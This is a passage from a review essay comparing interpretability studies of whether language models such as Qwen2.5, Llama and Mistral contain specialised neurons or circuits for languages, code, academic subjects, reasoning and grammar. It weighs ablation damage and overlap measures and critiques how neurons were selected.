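As the selection widens, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage falls from 12.9 to 2.6, and the ratio of the two overlaps falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons, and that wider selections add less specialised ones. They also note that larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons.

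But chance explains little of the change. After subtracting the chance level at 5%, the overlaps are 11.5% and 7.6%, and their ratio is still only 1.5. So the neurons just below the top seem to be shared much more widely. A comparison with random sets of the same size would show how much of the 16.6 points of cross-domain damage comes from general disruption.

Whether Qwen2.5-32B looks modular thus depends partly on how many neurons a researcher counts. Disabling 0.1% of the neurons to remove physical reasoning would do little harm to other domains but would leave most of the ability in place. Disabling 5% would remove more of the ability but also do more harm to other domains.

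### Languages, code and academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues examined three smaller models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code in one analysis, and four groups of academic subjects in another. The subject groups were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. In both analyses, they selected the 2% of neurons with the highest share of activity for each category, set them to zero and subtracted the effect of removing random neurons:

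| Categories | Largest overlap between two sets | Average damage to own category | Average damage to other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and code | 0.0029 | 1.82 to 3.37 (loss) | −0.060 to 0.006 (loss) |
| Academic subjects | 0.0162 | 12 to 18 points (accuracy) | 3 to 8 points (accuracy) |

Removing the neurons for a language or for code does highly selective damage. Without its Chinese neurons, Mistral-7B's loss on Chinese text rose by 8.58, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,000. Its loss on English rose by only 0.013. These average losses are clearer evidence than the paper's ratios of damage in the target category to average damage in the others, which reach 595 to 1. The ratios mean little because the average damage to other categories is close to zero and sometimes negative.

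The low overlap adds almost nothing to this evidence. It is below the chance level of 0.0101, probably because the method of selecting neurons by share keeps the sets apart. In Mistral-7B, the Spanish and Chinese sets, with 9,175 neurons each, shared about 53, the most of any pair. Two random sets of that size would share about 184.

For academic subjects, five of the six pairs of subject groups had a Jaccard index of at most 0.0015, as low as many of the values for languages. The exception was biomedicine and elementary science, whose index of 0.0115 to 0.0162 was slightly above chance, probably because both contain biology. Yet removing one subject group's neurons also harmed performance on the other groups. The models and selection rule were the same in both analyses, and the neuron sets were nearly disjoint in both, but the damage was very selective for languages and much less selective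 for subjects.

The damage matrices for subjects show some selectivity, though far less than those for languages, so Armstrong and colleagues go too far in describing them as flat. Removing a group's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on average for that group and by 3 to 8 points for the other groups, a ratio of up to 2.4. Removing the elementary science neurons lowered accuracy for every group, which raises the average damage to other groups. Despite the limited selectivity, a classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy.

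The paper attributes the contrast to the training data. Chinese, Spanish and code consist largely of different tokens, so training on one should mostly adjust weights that the others don't use. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and sentence structure, so training on them should adjust many of the same weights. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the training data. The two analyses also used different measures. One used loss on running text, which can rise without limit, and the other used accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can fall only to the level of guessing.

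Much of the separation between languages could also come from how a model chooses output words. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where a model turns its results into scores for tokens. A model might reason with the same neurons in both languages but need different ones to write the answer. Removing the Chinese output neurons would ruin its Chinese text whether or not the two languages shared reasoning neurons.

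### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues extended the damage test to a task that was in neither set of categories: 150 mathematical word problems in English. These are the changes in accuracy compared with removing random neurons, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
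| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

Removing the code neurons had by far the largest effect in all three models. These neurons had seemed specific to code when the damage matrix included only English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Adding mathematics shows that the label "code neurons" is too narrow. This result fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code tasks overlap and belong to the same cluster of formal reasoning.

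The two tasks may not share any reasoning, though. Word problems and code both contain many digits and symbols, and both require the model to carry values from one step to the next. The code neurons might process digits, process symbols, or carry values. Testing these neurons on copying numbers, and separately on logic problems without numbers, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, because with 150 problems, the difference between two accuracies of around 30% has a standard error of about 5 points. The effect of removing the code neurons is much larger than this, but the 10-point loss from removing Llama's Chinese neurons is less certain. The researchers suggest that this loss reflects mathematical content in Llama's Chinese training data, but they didn't examine that data. Llama also lost 13.3 points without its English neurons,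 so its mathematical ability may simply be more fragile.

### Formal and functional language skills

Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models separate formal from functional language skills, a division drawn from neuroscience. Formal skills concern correct form, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". Functional skills involve using language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box. The brain's language network supports different kinds of formal skills, while other networks support many of the functional ones. If language models are organised this way, circuits for formal tasks should overlap strongly with one another and weakly with circuits for functional tasks.

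The researchers compared five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task, they ranked the connections between components and kept the fewest top-ranked ones that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between formal circuits, 0.11 between functional circuits, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. Clustering the tasks by overlap also did not separate formal tasks from functional ones. For example, it grouped three grammar tasks together but then joined them to a task about comparing years.

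An overlap of 0.11 is well above chance. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections on average, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Two random circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.006, and the largest possible overlap is 0.24. Part of the overlap comes from the blocks of neurons between attention layers, because every circuit included every block. But when Hanna and colleagues excluded the connections common to all circuits, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

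They also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept that circuit intact, gave everything outside it the activations from the alternative prompt, and calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on the alternative) / (score of the intact model − score on the alternative)

Suppose the intact model's answer score is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the alternative. A circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8 = 0.85, so it reproduces most of the model's performance. A circuit that scores −3.2 has a faithfulness of only 0.1.

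By this measure, the two kinds of skill did separate. The median faithfulness was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task performed another formal task, and 0.14 for the same comparison among functional tasks. When a circuit from one group performed a task from the other, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering by faithfulness put all five formal tasks in their own group. The separation was clearer when the researchers used whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

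These results show a common limitation of overlap, which gives every connection in a circuit the same weight. Two circuits may share only the few connections that matter most, or many that hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues therefore regard faithfulness as a valid measure of how similar two mechanisms are. The formal tasks are more alike than tasks from different groups, but their circuits are not interchangeable. The median of 0.11 means that a formal circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

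### Language units and grammatical agreement

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion about a language network. They presented models with 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, the same contrast that neuroscientists use in brain scans, and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. Each unit is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next, rather than a neuron inside the layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 of these units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300.

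The researchers then removed these units from ten models and compared the damage with that from removing three random sets of units. Removing 0.125% of the units greatly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. Without 1% of its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool" instead of "jumps over the lazy dog".

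Hanna and colleagues doubt that this damage identifies a language network. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that selects units by large differences in activity can easily include them. Changing such units even slightly can ruin a model's performance on every task. Random sets contain few of these units, so damaging random sets doesn't control for this effect. A fairer comparison would use random units with equally large activations and also test tasks that need no language.

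Some evidence does support selective activity in the selected units. They responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic or code, which a unit with high activity on every input would not do. When the researchers used a small number of units, the selected ones also predicted activity in the human language network better than random ones did. But neither result shows that the damage from removing these units is selective.

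AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same approach to reasoning and social inference, and found specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social inference in four. Han and colleagues found the modular pattern in all six of their models. The contrast used to select units may explain part of this difference, because a unit that is more active during reasoning does not necessarily affect the answer.

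Narrower groups of language tasks may share more units than language skills in general do. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to grammatical agreement, the matching of word forms, as in "the keys are" and "the key is". They found that different types of agreement draw on the same units.

The difference in tasks helps reconcile the two results on language. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, so both tasks test agreement in 10 of the 28 language pairs. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks are more varied, covering agreement but also category membership (a rose is a flower) and the rule that "ever" needs a negative context. Both studies could be right if models have shared components for agreement but no single network for all formal language skills.

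### Where the disagreements come from

The main differences between the studies with overlap or damage figures are:

| Study | Weights, in billions | Categories | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 | Grammar and three kinds of reasoning | Top 0.1% of neurons by attribution at one token |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 | Languages and code, or academic subjects | Top 2% of neurons by share of activity |
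| Hanna and colleagues | 2 to 8 | Formal and functional language skills | Connections that preserve 85% of performance |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Up to 13 | Language, reasoning and social inference | Top-ranked units by difference in activity |

In Armstrong and colleagues' study, damage was much more selective for languages and code than for academic subjects. This is the clearest evidence that categories matter, because the models and selection rule stayed the same. The study's academic subjects also divide knowledge differently from Han and colleagues' domains. Biology and history exams may both require recall, reading and some reasoning, while predicting whether an object sinks and solving an equation have less in common. A model could therefore have partly separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning but few separate neurons for different academic subjects.

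The damage ratio also depends on how many neurons are selected. For subjects, it reached 2.4 when Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% of the neurons. Han and colleagues' headline ratio is about 10, but in Qwen2.5-32B the ratio was 4.7 with 1% of neurons selected and 2.6 with 5%. At similar fractions, the two studies' ratios are much closer than their conclusions suggest. The comparison is rough because one study set neurons to zero and the other gave them misleading activations, but it weakens the case for a sharp boundary between modular reasoning and non-modular subjects.

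Something similar may explain why Hanna and colleagues' results differ. They required each circuit to preserve most of the model's performance, so their circuits had to include less specialised parts too. Their median overlap was 0.15 between formal circuits and 0.11 across groups, a ratio of 1.4. Han and colleagues found the same overlap ratio when they selected 5% of the neurons. The exact match is a coincidence, since the units differ, but in both cases the groups look less distinct once the profiles include more than the most important parts.

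The effect of model size is harder to assess. In Han and colleagues' study, size had no obvious effect on the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap, which was 3.5 in the 24-billion-weight model, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-weight models and 4.3 in the largest model. Armstrong and colleagues found that damage to languages and code increased with size, from 1.82 to 3.37, but their three models came from different families, so training data or design could be responsible. All the models in Armstrong and colleagues' and Hanna and colleagues' studies are smaller than the smallest one in Han and colleagues' main analysis. Separate parts for reasoning could therefore emerge between 8 and 24 billion weights, though none of these results shows that they do.

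A direct test would apply both selection rules to the same tasks in several sizes of model from one family, removing equal numbers of neurons each time. If removing the neurons selected by attribution caused selective damage to kinds of reasoning even in the 7-billion-weight model, size would not be needed to explain the disagreement. If it also caused selective damage to academic subjects, the share-based selection would be the more likely reason that Armstrong and colleagues found so little selective damage.
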